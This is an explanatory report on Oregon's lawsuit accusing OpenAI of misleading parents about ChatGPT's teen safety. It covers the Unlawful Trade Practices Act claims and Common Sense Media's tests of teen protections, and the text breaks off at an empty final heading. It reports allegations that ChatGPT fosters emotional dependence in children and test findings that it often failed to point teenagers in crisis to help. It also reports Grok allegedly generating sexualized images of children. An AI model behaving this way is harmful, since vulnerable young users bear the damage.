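# Oregon's Lawsuit Against OpenAI over ChatGPT and Child Safety

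## The lawsuit and the terms needed to follow it

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a computer program that answers typed or spoken messages in conversational language. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, makes it. On 17 November 2026 the state of Oregon sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms children and that the company has misled parents about how safe it is. Dan Rayfield, Oregon's attorney general, brought the case in Multnomah County Circuit Court, the state trial court in Portland. The state wants at least $2.035 billion in damages, plus civil penalties and a court order requiring stronger safeguards.

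In the Oregon Department of Justice's press release announcing the case, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026), Rayfield said that OpenAI knows ChatGPT is harming children, has failed to fix it in any meaningful way, and has misled the public about its safety. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company would keep consulting experts and strengthening its protections (Megaw, *Oregon Says ChatGPT’s Teen Safety Tools Don’t Work, Seeks Over $2 Billion*, 2026).

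The main law in the case is Oregon's Unlawful Trade Practices Act (UTPA), a consumer protection statute that bars listed deceptive and unconscionable business practices and lets the attorney general sue over them. In a 53-page complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe for kids, according to *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026), a report by the state's public broadcaster, OPB. The state also calls the violations wilful, which under the UTPA means that the business knew, or should have known, that its conduct broke the statute. Oregon therefore does not have to show that anyone at OpenAI set out to break the law.

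The UTPA is a general statute that applies to all sorts of trades. In the Oregon Department of Justice's *What you should know about how Oregon’s laws may affect your company’s...* (2024), Ellen Rosenblum, Rayfield's predecessor, warned companies against assuming that Oregon law leaves AI unregulated, and listed the UTPA first among the statutes that apply to it. That is the department's reading, and a judge still has to decide how the UTPA applies to a chatbot's conversations with teenagers. A state can also bring claims that rest on judge-made law instead of a statute. Two common ones, each with its own legal tests, are negligence (a failure to take reasonable care that causes foreseeable harm) and public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as health or safety).

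"OpenAI" refers to a group of legal entities, and the choice of defendants determines who would have to pay a judgment or obey an order. Florida's attorney general sued in June 2026, and the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) names five of these entities: OpenAI Global, LLC; OpenAI Foundation; OpenAI OpCo, LLC; OpenAI Group PBC; and OpenAI Holdings, LLC. Florida also sued Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally. In Oregon, Rayfield's statements refer to OpenAI as a whole, and neither OPB nor Megaw lists the entities or reports that the state sued Altman. It is unconfirmed whether he is a defendant there, and Oregon's defendants can't be inferred from Florida's because each state chooses its own.

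### What kind of case this is

Oregon voters elect the attorney general for a four-year term. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *"DOJ and Me" Toolkit*, the legislature created the office in 1891, and the attorney general is the state's chief law officer and leads the department, which serves as state government's law firm. News reports often call attorneys general "top law enforcement officials", which can make a suit like this sound like a criminal case.

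Oregon's lawsuit is a civil case, so nobody at OpenAI can go to prison over it, and a win for the state would not be a conviction. The burden of proof is also lower. A civil plaintiff usually has to show only that its version is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Florida has both a civil suit and a criminal investigation under way. Its Office of Statewide Prosecution opened the investigation after prosecutors read the chat logs between ChatGPT and the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office.

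Families have also sued OpenAI, but their cases work differently. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued in the California Superior Court in San Francisco for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. (Strict products liability holds a manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care.) In such a suit, the family has to connect the chatbot's answers to one person's death, and any damages compensate for that loss.

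A state sues on behalf of the public. If it claims that a company misled consumers, it can compare what the company told them with how the product worked, without first proving that a particular child was harmed. It can also seek penalties, and court orders that protect every user in the state. If it also asks for damages, it has to prove a loss and show that the company's conduct caused it, which is harder without a single death or injury to base the proof on.

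### Complaint, allegation and remedy

The complaint is the document that opens a civil lawsuit. In it the plaintiff, here the state, states what it alleges, which laws it is suing under, and what it wants the court to order. An allegation is a factual claim that the plaintiff intends to prove but has not yet proved. Every factual claim in Oregon's complaint, including those about what OpenAI knew and what ChatGPT tells teenagers, is an allegation until a court rules on it or OpenAI admits it.

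Oregon asks for three remedies:

- Damages are money that compensates for a loss the plaintiff proves.
- A civil penalty is a sum paid to the state for each violation of a statute, whatever loss the violation caused. Its size depends on how many violations the court counts. Under the UTPA it also depends on the violations being wilful.
- An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A company that disobeys one risks being held in contempt of court.

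As Megaw points out, the headline figure is the minimum the state claims in damages, and no court has awarded any of it.

### From complaint to trial

A civil case in an Oregon court usually moves through these stages:

1. The plaintiff files the complaint and serves it, which means formally delivering a copy to each defendant.
2. The defendant responds. Oregon's rules of civil procedure allow 30 days from service. The defendant can file an answer, which admits or denies each allegation and raises any defences, or it can first ask the judge to dismiss the case. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks only whether the law would give a remedy for them. If OpenAI files such a motion and loses, that will not mean the judge believes the state.
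3. In discovery, each side demands documents from the other and questions witnesses under oath. This stage matters a great deal in a case about what a company knew, because it gives the state a way to get at internal messages and test results.
4. Either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on the ground that the parties have no real dispute about the facts that matter.
5. At trial the two sides present their evidence, and a judge or jury decides what the plaintiff has proved. The losing side can then appeal.

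The parties can settle at any point, as happens in many large state cases. A recent example is Oregon's case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Attorney General Rosenblum sued on 24 October 2023 in a federal court in California, in a complaint that 33 states joined, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rosenblum, Bipartisan AG Coalition Sue Meta (Facebook and Instagram)* (2023). The states alleged that Meta had designed features to addict children while assuring the public that its platforms were safe for them, allegations similar to those in the OpenAI case. KIRO 7 reported that Meta tried several times to block a trial and failed, and Seattle's Child attributed the long delay to the company's repeated attempts to narrow the states' case.

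In the settlement of 26 August 2026, Meta agreed to rebuild core parts of Instagram and Facebook around the safety of young users, and Oregon's share of the money was more than $125 million, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Dan Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement Forcing Meta to Redesign Instagram* (2026). The Meta case took 34 months from filing to settlement. That is only a rough guide to the OpenAI case, which a single state has brought in its own court, but a trial in 2027 would be quick by comparison.

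### Who may use ChatGPT

OpenAI lets people use ChatGPT from the age of 13 but requires those under 18 to have consent from a parent or guardian. Oregon alleges that the company often fails to confirm this consent, OPB reported. If that is right, a 13-year-old can have an account without their parents knowing, and assurances addressed to parents will not reach those who most need to consider them.

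OpenAI added protections and parental controls for users aged 13 to 17 on 18 August 2026, three months before Oregon sued (ABC7 San Francisco, *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety*, 2026). The state disputes that these measures closed the gaps.

The state says hundreds of thousands of people in Oregon use ChatGPT, according to Megaw. Oregon has a little over four million people. The figure covers users of every age, so it does not show how many are teenagers, or how many of those teenagers talked to ChatGPT about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A court that had to count violations or measure harm to children would need narrower numbers, which OpenAI is the party most likely to have.

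### Why Oregon sued, and why now

Rayfield announced the suit with the Keeping Kids Safe Initiative, which the Oregon Department of Justice describes as a statewide effort to protect children "online and offline". The initiative's stated aim is to hold companies accountable for endangering kids and lying to parents about safety. Its visible work so far has been lawsuits. Baumhardt (2026), in *Oregon sues OpenAI for $2 billion, alleging it endangered children, misled public*, counts the Meta case as part of the initiative, although Oregon filed that case three years before the initiative launched and settled it in August.

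A second new case followed within a week, on 23 November, when Oregon sued X Corp. and several SpaceX companies over Grok, the AI assistant on the social media platform X. Virginia filed a similar suit. Oregon alleges that Grok generated and distributed sexualized images of children and that its operators misled consumers about the safeguards. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) reports that Rayfield chose the same court and statute as in the OpenAI suit. SpaceX's AI company replied that the people who made such images had deliberately broken its terms of service and worked around its protections. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok Accountable* (2026) places the Grok suit within the initiative too. The alleged harms are quite different, but in both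 cases the state is using a consumer protection law to challenge the design of an AI product.

Rayfield told OPB that no single event in Oregon led to the OpenAI suit. He cited incidents elsewhere in the country and a worry that the technology is moving faster than consumer protections. He said AI tools could be "incredibly amazing" if they live up to their promise, but that "what we're seeing on the other side is devastation". Eight other states had sued OpenAI the month before.

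The lack of a local incident does little to weaken the claim that OpenAI misled people, because parents in Oregon saw the same assurances as parents anywhere else. It is a bigger problem for the damages claim, because deaths in other states are not losses to Oregon, though they may help show what OpenAI knew and when.

Two attacks on Oregon schools were in the news when Rayfield filed. In October a teenager shot and killed three children and a teacher at Silver Rail Elementary in Bend. Multiple sources have linked the attacker to online extremist groups, but investigators have not said whether those ties mattered to the shooting. In September a student released toxic chemicals at Benson High School, an attack the Multnomah County District Attorney's office blamed on the influence of online extremist groups. OPB asked Rayfield whether OpenAI's products were involved in either attack. He declined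 to say, citing the ongoing investigation, so their involvement is neither confirmed nor ruled out. Nothing made public so far connects ChatGPT to either attack.

### The case in early December 2026

By early December the case was less than three weeks old, and the press does not appear to have covered any filing after the complaint. If OpenAI had not yet responded in court, that would mean little, because its 30 days to respond would run until 17 December even if the state had served it on the day it sued.

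The only reported development is an announcement made outside the court. On 23 November, the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group that tests chatbots by posing as children, said that its earlier research, *Fake Friend*, is helping Oregon's case. The claim comes from the group's own press release, relayed in Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), and the group has a stake in the outcome.

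## The claim that OpenAI misled parents

The state must show that OpenAI's conduct is one of the practices the UTPA forbids, because a mismatch between what OpenAI told parents about ChatGPT and how the product behaved is not automatically illegal.

### What the UTPA forbids

The Act runs from ORS 646.605 to 646.656 (ORS stands for Oregon Revised Statutes, the state's code of laws). The main list is in section 646.608 of the Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 646*. Legislators have been adding to it for more than fifty years, so false advertising now sits alongside pyramid clubs and mercury thermometers. A shorter list in section 646.607 includes unconscionable tactics, meaning grossly unfair ways of dealing with customers. Five provisions could matter in a case about a chatbot:

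- 646.608(1)(e) bars a business from representing that its goods or services have characteristics, uses, benefits or qualities that they do not have.
- 646.608(1)(i) bars advertising a service with the intent not to provide it as advertised. The state would have to prove that intent.
- 646.608(1)(t) requires a business to disclose any "known material defect" when it delivers goods or a service.
- 646.608(1)(u) covers any other unfair or deceptive conduct, but only if the attorney general has first adopted a rule declaring that conduct unfair or deceptive.
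- 646.607(1) bars unconscionable tactics "in connection with selling, renting or disposing of" goods or services.

Press reports on the complaint name the Act but give no paragraph numbers, so it is unconfirmed which of these Oregon has pleaded. The accusation that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT as safe for kids is closest to (1)(e). The state also alleges an "unfair, unjust, shocking, and unconscionable outcome", a phrase OPB quotes from the complaint, which suggests 646.607(1). Rayfield's predecessor described that provision in nearly the same terms in *What you should know about how Oregon’s laws may affect your company* (Rosenblum, 2024), warning businesses against tactics that are "unfair, unjust or shocking to the conscience".

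Section 646.632 lets a "prosecuting attorney", which in this Act means the attorney general or a district attorney, sue to stop an unlawful practice. The state does not have to prove that the practice actually confused anyone.

Oregon's suit also affects consumers' own suits under the UTPA. A final judgment for the state would be prima facie evidence in those suits, establishing the unlawful practice unless OpenAI rebutted it. The one-year deadline for private UTPA claims over the same conduct is paused while the state's case is pending. But if OpenAI settled by signing an assurance of voluntary compliance, a formal undertaking to the state about its future conduct, private plaintiffs could not use that document as evidence of a violation. This gives OpenAI a reason to settle apart from the amount of money Oregon seeks.

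### What OpenAI told parents

In an interview with OPB, Rayfield accused the company of assuring parents that ChatGPT is safe while it continues to cause harm. Because this is his summary, a court will want to see the company's own words, when it published them and who was meant to read them.

*Oregon is suing OpenAI over teen safety* (Nair, 2026), which is based on a reading of the full complaint, quotes OpenAI's public statement that parents with linked teen accounts can "receive safety notifications in limited high-risk situations". OpenAI also says that it automatically places users in ChatGPT for Teens if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its age prediction software estimates that they are under 18. The state disputes OpenAI's claims about both the alerts and the age prediction. According to Megaw, the state also disputes the claim that ChatGPT for Teens addressed existing safety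 gaps.

The Florida Attorney General's complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's parental controls page and the words "Built with safety in mind", News From The States reported. The first numbered paragraph then reads, in full, "Not so." It is unconfirmed whether Oregon's complaint also quotes OpenAI's line.

These statements differ in how easily anyone could prove them wrong:

| What OpenAI told the public | How a court could check it |
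|---|---|
| Linked parents can receive alerts in limited high-risk situations | Compare the conversations that met OpenAI's criteria with the alerts it sent |
| Teenagers go into the teen version automatically | Look at which version minors' accounts received |
| ChatGPT for Teens addressed existing safety gaps | Identify the gaps, then test each one |
| Users under 18 need a parent's consent | Find out whether OpenAI confirmed consent, and whether the rule implied that it would |
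| ChatGPT's parental controls are "built with safety in mind" | No obvious test |

Courts usually refuse to hold companies liable for general praise, which lawyers call puffery, partly because buyers expect sellers to praise their products and don't treat the praise as information. Another reason is that (1)(e) requires the state to name a characteristic or benefit that the service lacks. "Built with safety in mind" describes what the designers were thinking about, and it could be true of a dangerous product. But a parent who reads that alerts are available has learned something specific and may supervise a child less closely as a result.

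The word "safe" falls between the two. OpenAI can argue that no reasonable parent takes it to mean a chatbot never gives a harmful answer. The state can reply that (1)(e) covers safety because it is a quality, and that parents read the word together with a list of specific protections. The state's case will be stronger if it ties each general assurance to a feature that did not work.

### The claim as four premises

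The state's argument has four parts:

1. OpenAI made a statement about ChatGPT's safety for children.
2. The statement was false or misleading.
3. It concerned a service that the UTPA covers.
4. OpenAI knew, or should have known, that it was breaking the law.

Under (1)(e), the first three are enough to establish a violation, and the state could then ask for an injunction. To collect civil penalties, the state must also prove the fourth, which is the test for a wilful violation.

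#### Statements and silence

OpenAI can object to the first premise by arguing that Oregon treats rules and omissions as promises. For example, OpenAI requires teenagers to have a parent's consent. Nair reports the state's allegation that until August 2026 OpenAI did not verify this consent at sign-up, and that a phone number or email address was enough to open an account. But the requirement is addressed to users, so OpenAI could say that it never promised to check.

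The state will probably respond by citing 646.608(2), under which a representation can be any assertion "by words or conduct", including a failure to disclose a fact. On that reading, a parent who learns that consent is required can reasonably expect the company to have some way of getting it.

Silence about a known risk is harder. Suppose that OpenAI had published nothing at all about teenagers, but its own tests showed that ChatGPT sometimes helped them hide an eating disorder. The state could try two routes:

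- Under (1)(t), it would have to show a defect that was both known and material, and that OpenAI failed to disclose it on delivery. OpenAI could answer that an occasional bad response is a normal limitation of a chatbot. Rosenblum takes a broad view of this duty and applies it to a developer that "has reason to know" that its product regularly generates false information. The statute itself has only the word "known", so a judge could reject that view.
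- Under (1)(e), read together with 646.608(2), the state could treat the silence itself as a misrepresentation. It would then avoid the word "material", but it would have to explain what the silence led parents to believe.

The second route works best when a company describes a feature but leaves out a limitation that changes its value. According to Nair, OpenAI has said that a newly linked account may not produce alerts for the first few hours. The state can point to this as a specific omission if OpenAI did not tell parents when they linked their accounts, but that part of the claim is much weaker if it did.

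The state argues that alerts may never reach a parent because linking accounts is optional. It cites an OpenAI help page that tells parents they can "optionally link accounts", so OpenAI can reply that it disclosed the limitation it is accused of hiding. The state would then have to argue that the help page did not correct the impression that OpenAI's more prominent statements gave.

#### A promise that OpenAI usually keeps

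OpenAI can answer the second premise by arguing that its sentences are literally true, because they say only that parents "can" receive alerts in "limited" situations. It can add that (1)(e) omits the word "misleading", while several neighbouring paragraphs, such as those on price reductions and prizes, forbid "false or misleading" statements. The state will probably answer that the broad definition of a representation covers what a statement implies as well as what it literally says.

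Suppose 100 teenagers with linked accounts have conversations that meet OpenAI's own criteria for an alert, and the parents of 95 receive one. A promise to alert every parent would be false for five families. But OpenAI wrote only that parents can receive alerts, and 95 out of 100 is good evidence that the feature exists and works as described. If the parents of only 20 had received one, the state could reasonably argue that the service lacked the advertised benefit. The UTPA sets no percentage, so a judge or jury would have to decide what rate is enough.

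The phrase "limited high-risk situations" makes the claim harder to judge, because parents can't tell from it which conversations qualify. OpenAI could say that any missed alert fell outside the limits, but that is hard to argue for the conversations in the state's main evidence. Testers from the nonprofit Common Sense Media talked about suicidal thoughts and self-harm on newly linked accounts, and no alert followed.

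The claim about automatic placement is also ambiguous. Common Sense Media found that accounts registered to adults stayed in the adult version after testers told the chatbot they were 13. If OpenAI promised to move anyone who says in conversation that they are a teenager, that finding contradicts the promise. If the promise covered only users who gave a teenage age at registration, the finding shows only that the age prediction software missed the testers, and the state would have to prove that OpenAI had overstated how well the software worked.

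#### A service that nobody buys

OpenAI could object to the third premise by arguing that a consumer protection law needs a consumer transaction, and that many people use ChatGPT without paying. This is a weak objection to the deception claim, because the Act defines trade as "advertising, offering or distributing, whether by sale, rental or otherwise", and giving people access to a free app is distributing a service. Rosenblum also wrote that developers may have to disclose limitations to "purchasers and users".

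A related objection is that the parent who reads the assurance is not the teenager who uses the product. Rosenblum maintains that a misrepresentation can be unlawful even if the business did not make it directly to the consumer. Parents are also part of the arrangement because OpenAI's own rules require their consent for teenagers to use the product.

The lack of a price matters more for other claims. The ban on unconscionable tactics applies to "selling, renting or disposing of" a service, and it is uncertain whether letting someone use a chatbot for free counts as disposing of it. Families who bring a class action under the UTPA would have to show an ascertainable loss of money or property to recover statutory damages, which are fixed sums set by law. A parent who paid nothing may not have such a loss.

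#### What OpenAI should have known

Under the UTPA, a business acts wilfully only if it at least had reason to know that its conduct "was a violation". OpenAI could have known that some alerts failed without knowing that its advertising was illegal. It can argue that it believed its statements and that the law on chatbots was unsettled.

Oregon has a good reply to the second point. In guidance published on 24 December 2024, almost two years before the lawsuit, Rosenblum told companies that the UTPA covers AI and named ChatGPT as an example of the technology. The guidance is limited as evidence of notice, because it doesn't mention children and states that it is not legal advice for any particular situation. But a court may not need it, because any large company knows that it may not advertise features that don't work. The dispute will therefore probably be about what OpenAI knew of ChatGPT's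 performance.

Whether OpenAI's violation was wilful could depend on the date. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, Common Sense Media published its results on 7 October, and Oregon sued on 17 November. In the six weeks before the suit, OpenAI had a public report that alerts were failing. If it left its statements unchanged, the state can argue that it should have known they were wrong. For the first seven weeks, the state will need other evidence, such as internal test results or complaints from parents. A court could find that the same statement became a wilful violation only in October.

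### Does it matter whether parents cared?

OpenAI might also argue that its statements made no difference, because teenagers would have used ChatGPT no matter what their parents read on its help pages. An Oregon case about an energy drink makes that argument much less useful.

In 2014 Oregon sued Living Essentials, the maker of 5-hour ENERGY, over advertising that credited the drink's effects to ingredients such as vitamins as well as caffeine. *Rosenblum v. Living Essentials*, an account from the National Association of Attorneys General, describes the case as long-running. The case depended on materiality, meaning whether a misstatement would matter to a consumer deciding what to buy. In 2021 the Oregon Court of Appeals ruled that the state had to prove materiality.

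The Washington Legal Foundation (2023), a group that favours limits on business regulation, summarises the arguments for that requirement: comparable laws, including the federal Lanham Act on false advertising, require materiality, and without it Oregon could punish statements that had no potential to mislead a reasonable consumer. On the other side, the Oregon Trial Lawyers Association filed a *Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2021), a brief from someone outside the case, urging the state's highest court to review the decision. It argued that the Court of Appeals had misread two core provisions, 646.608(1)(b) and (1)(e), and undermined the purpose of the Act.

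In *State ex rel Rosenblum v. Living Essentials, LLC* (2023), the Oregon Supreme Court agreed with the state that, under the provisions at issue, it does not have to prove that a misrepresentation was material to purchasing decisions. The court also rejected the argument that the provisions violate free-speech rights. The statute's wording supports the ruling on materiality, since the legislature included "material" in (1)(t) but not in (1)(e). Adams (2023) warned in *Oregon High Court Ruling on Materiality in Consumer-Deception Cases Creates New Risks* that the decision could have far-reaching effects across the consumer goods industries.

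Under this decision, Oregon can prove that OpenAI violated (1)(e) without showing that any parent chose ChatGPT because of the promised alerts. The state doesn't need surveys of what parents read or testimony about why they let their children sign up. It still has to prove that the statement was false. The decision doesn't turn general praise into a factual claim or help the state prove damages.

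The decision in *Living Essentials* may matter more for smaller features than for the alerts. Few people would doubt that a warning about a suicidal child is material to a parent, so the state could probably have met the stricter test with those. Common Sense Media also found that teenagers could get around the study hours a parent had set by deleting a short prefix from their prompt. Before the decision, OpenAI might have argued that no family chooses a chatbot for that feature. That would no longer be a defence if the company had misdescribed how the control worked.

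The energy drink case also shows that lawsuits like this one can take years. After the Supreme Court ruled, the case went back to the lower court, and the Oregon Court of Appeals issued its decision in *State v. Living Essentials, LLC* in September 2024, ten years after the state sued.

### What "unconscionable" adds

A deception claim depends on what a company told people, so OpenAI could fix the problem for the future by changing its wording and leaving the product as it is. For example, it could tell parents that alerts often fail. A claim of unconscionable tactics can challenge the product itself. The state does not have to identify a false statement, so this claim could succeed even if a court found that every sentence on OpenAI's website was true or was only praise.

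The Oregon Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to feel human, and that this hooks children into an emotional dependence that can harm those who are already vulnerable. A parent who knew all about the alerts could still have no protection against that dependence.

The unconscionability claim is harder to fit to the statute than the deception claim. The complaint refers to an unconscionable outcome, while 646.607 forbids unconscionable tactics. A terrible outcome does not prove that OpenAI used such a tactic, so the state will have to identify something the company did, such as a design choice meant to keep teenagers talking, and connect it to selling, renting or disposing of the service.

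The Act's examples of unconscionable tactics don't mention children. The closest example is knowingly taking advantage of a customer's "ignorance", and the state could argue that a 13-year-old does not understand why a chatbot seems to care about them. To rely on that example, the state would have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, because the "should have known" standard for wilfulness would not be enough. The list is open-ended, so a court could also find that a tactic aimed at young users is unconscionable even if it isn't listed.

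## How ChatGPT's teen protections work and what tests found

Whether OpenAI misled parents depends largely on what ChatGPT for Teens does in practice. OpenAI switches on extra instructions, filters and menu options for any account it believes belongs to someone aged 13 to 17. The teen version is not a separate app or AI model, and if OpenAI mistakes a 14-year-old for an adult, the account does not get these protections.

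### How OpenAI identifies teenagers

According to OpenAI's help centre page *ChatGPT for Teens*, an account enters the teen version if the user gives an age under 18, an identity check shows that they are under 18, or age prediction estimates that they are.

A 13-year-old can sign up for ChatGPT with a false birth date. The Youth AI Safety Institute, the research arm of Common Sense Media, registered accounts with ages from 13 to 19 for its assessment *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), and ChatGPT never asked for proof of age. OpenAI relies on age-prediction software to identify teenagers who sign up as adults. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, the software uses the account's age, the times when the user is active, how they use ChatGPT over time and the age they gave. It may also use the general topics they discuss, and its estimate can override the birth date they entered,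 according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. An adult mistakenly placed in the teen version can leave it by taking a selfie for Persona, an identity-verification company.

Fried reported in *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* (2026) that OpenAI says age prediction can take up to two weeks, and that in the meantime users get some added protections, which are weaker than those in the teen version.

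The system can also wrongly move a teenager to adult status. The teen protections then switch off, the link to the parent's account ends and the alerts stop. OpenAI notifies the parent, but only the teenager can complete the age check that would correct the mistake, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. The parent therefore needs the teenager's cooperation to restore the protections.

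A teenager can also avoid the protections entirely. When OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, Consumer Reports pointed out that children could open a second account with another email address or use ChatGPT without logging in.

### How a parent links an account

A parent or teenager can link their ChatGPT accounts by sending the other an invitation by email or phone number, which the other has to accept, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. The steps OpenAI lists don't include a check that the adult is the teenager's parent. The parent can then turn features off, set Quiet Hours during which the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and receive safety alerts, but can't read the conversations.

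Linking is optional, and the parent or the teenager can undo it at any time. If the teenager unlinks, OpenAI tells the parent, but the alerts stop. Teenagers without a linked parent still get the teen version's content protections, but OpenAI won't alert anyone if they start talking about suicide. How much protection the alerts provide therefore depends heavily on the share of teenage accounts with a linked parent, a figure Oregon could ask for in discovery.

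### What changes in the answers

The "Reduce sensitive content" setting is on by default for teenagers, who can't turn it off, although a linked parent may be able to. It is meant to reduce graphic material, viral challenges, content that promotes extreme beauty ideals, and romantic, sexual or violent roleplay.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, also includes rules for treating users under 18. OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that its updated rules bar ChatGPT from romantic talk with teenagers, from fostering emotional dependence and from suggesting that it is conscious or has feelings. The company also promised break reminders, and homework reminders that steer students towards Study mode, in which ChatGPT gives hints instead of answers.

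### What triggers a parental alert

OpenAI lists three situations in which it may alert a linked parent:

- Trained reviewers identify a serious concern about self-harm.
- Trained reviewers identify behaviour that may be associated with disordered eating and could signal a health concern.
- OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over conversations about acts of violence.

OpenAI alerts a parent about self-harm or an eating disorder only if software flags the conversation and a person then judges it serious enough. The parent receives a short description of the concern by email, text message or push notification, but no transcript. OpenAI aims to send alerts within an hour, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute, but warns parents that the alerts are not real-time monitoring and may not catch every concern.

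OpenAI announced the eating-disorder alerts on 18 August 2026 but did not start sending them until 10 September. In between, a parent who had read the announcement could have believed the alerts were already working.

### How Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts between 13 July and 17 August, just before the launch. It repeated the tests between 25 August and 28 September, after checking that its accounts were in the teen version. Testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half in each period.

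Before the launch, the testers used paid accounts, some registered as 13-year-olds with a linked parent and others as 17-year-olds without one. Afterwards they added free accounts, ages in between, and several accounts registered as 19-year-olds to test age prediction.

The Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18, the worst of its five ratings. Tom Siegel, the Institute's executive director, recommended that teenagers not use ChatGPT, according to KQED's *ChatGPT for Teens Has Special Safeguards* (2026). On the Institute's eight principles, ChatGPT was rated unacceptable risk on two, high risk on four and moderate risk on two. The Institute bases the overall rating on how severe and how likely each harm is, not on an average of those eight ratings.

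Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), and helped advise the company on the original parental controls. These ties make it harder to dismiss the assessment as hostile. The Institute also sent OpenAI a draft before publication and made some corrections.

### Answers to teenagers in crisis

The Institute wrote 390 prompts about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them called for a crisis resource. Testers ran these on linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

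| What ChatGPT's answer included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| A named crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A suggestion to turn to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The categories overlap, and the Institute did not count a trusted adult as a crisis resource. An answer that urged a teenager to tell their mother right away could therefore be among the 26% that failed.

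The drop from 77% to 74% is only about six prompts and could easily be chance. The drop in answers naming a hotline is larger and mostly comes from a few topics. The share fell from 63% to 3% on prompts about depression and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% on drugs and alcohol. ChatGPT named no hotline for eating disorders in either period.

The Institute tests for five severe harms and expects a product to offer help in at least 95% of the cases that call for it. ChatGPT fell short on three: suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and psychosis or mania. The Institute found that ChatGPT generally refused to provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food, but too often failed to direct teenagers to help.

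Other changes after the launch made the answers less useful in an emergency. Almost all answers to the crisis prompts before the launch included a question, often to check whether the teenager was safe at that moment, but only 13% did afterwards. The answers also became about half as long, but on a matched set of prompts their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade.

OpenAI disputes the hotline result, telling Axios that its own, larger dataset shows an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the period. Both findings could be true. The Institute measured how often ChatGPT named a hotline in response to a fixed set of prompts, while a count across all teenage users would also rise if more of them talked about suicide. To resolve the dispute, OpenAI would have to show how often ChatGPT displayed a hotline when one was needed.

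### The missing alerts

Testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent account to find out what triggers an alert. They posed as four teenagers: one who was suicidal, one who self-harmed and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and the testers were explicit about the danger from the first few exchanges. No alerts arrived, either within an hour or later.

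The Institute did receive four alerts on accounts it had used for weeks. Before the launch, testers ran 990 prompts on one linked account, 541 of which called for a crisis resource. They received two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after it. After the launch, they ran 450 prompts on another account, 251 of which called for a crisis resource, and again received two alerts. These arrived within an hour of testing on the topic but did not show the parent when the conversation had taken place.

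The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on a build-up of worrying conversations rather than on how serious any one of them is. OpenAI offered a simpler explanation, saying that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts can start and that most of the testing may have ended before then. The Institute checked its new accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, but it did not say how many were in each group.

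Either explanation could account for most of the results, because the accounts with weeks of history had also been linked for weeks. The results from accounts linked for longer than three hours are evidence against OpenAI only if the testers held their conversations after the three hours had passed. A better test would be to link a new account, wait a day and then have one explicit conversation.

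Even if OpenAI is right, the delay is a problem because parents may link accounts when they are worried about their child that evening, before the alerts would start working. After reviewing the Institute's draft, OpenAI updated a help page to mention the waiting period, so parents who linked accounts in August and September may not have known about it.

Oregon may have described the results too broadly. According to OPB, the state wrote that ChatGPT for Teens did not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, but in the assessment, two alerts did arrive after the launch.

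### The 13-year-olds with adult accounts

Testers also pretended to be 13 while using accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They told ChatGPT their supposed age and talked about puberty, middle-school homework and summer camps. Over seven days they ran about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged that age, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teen version. A parent who saw those replies might assume that the teen protections were on.

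OpenAI replied that it deliberately uses several signals instead of accepting the age a user states. This is reasonable because an adult might be writing a story in the voice of a 13-year-old or asking a question for their child. The test also lasted only one week, and OpenAI says it may need two, so the test does not show that the software would never have caught these users.

But OpenAI also said in June 2026 that it puts users into the more protective version when it is not confident about their age, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI*. Someone who registers as 19 and repeatedly claims to be 13 is a clear case of uncertainty. OpenAI says it adds some protections while it decides, but the testers saw no change.

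### Roleplay, friendship and homework

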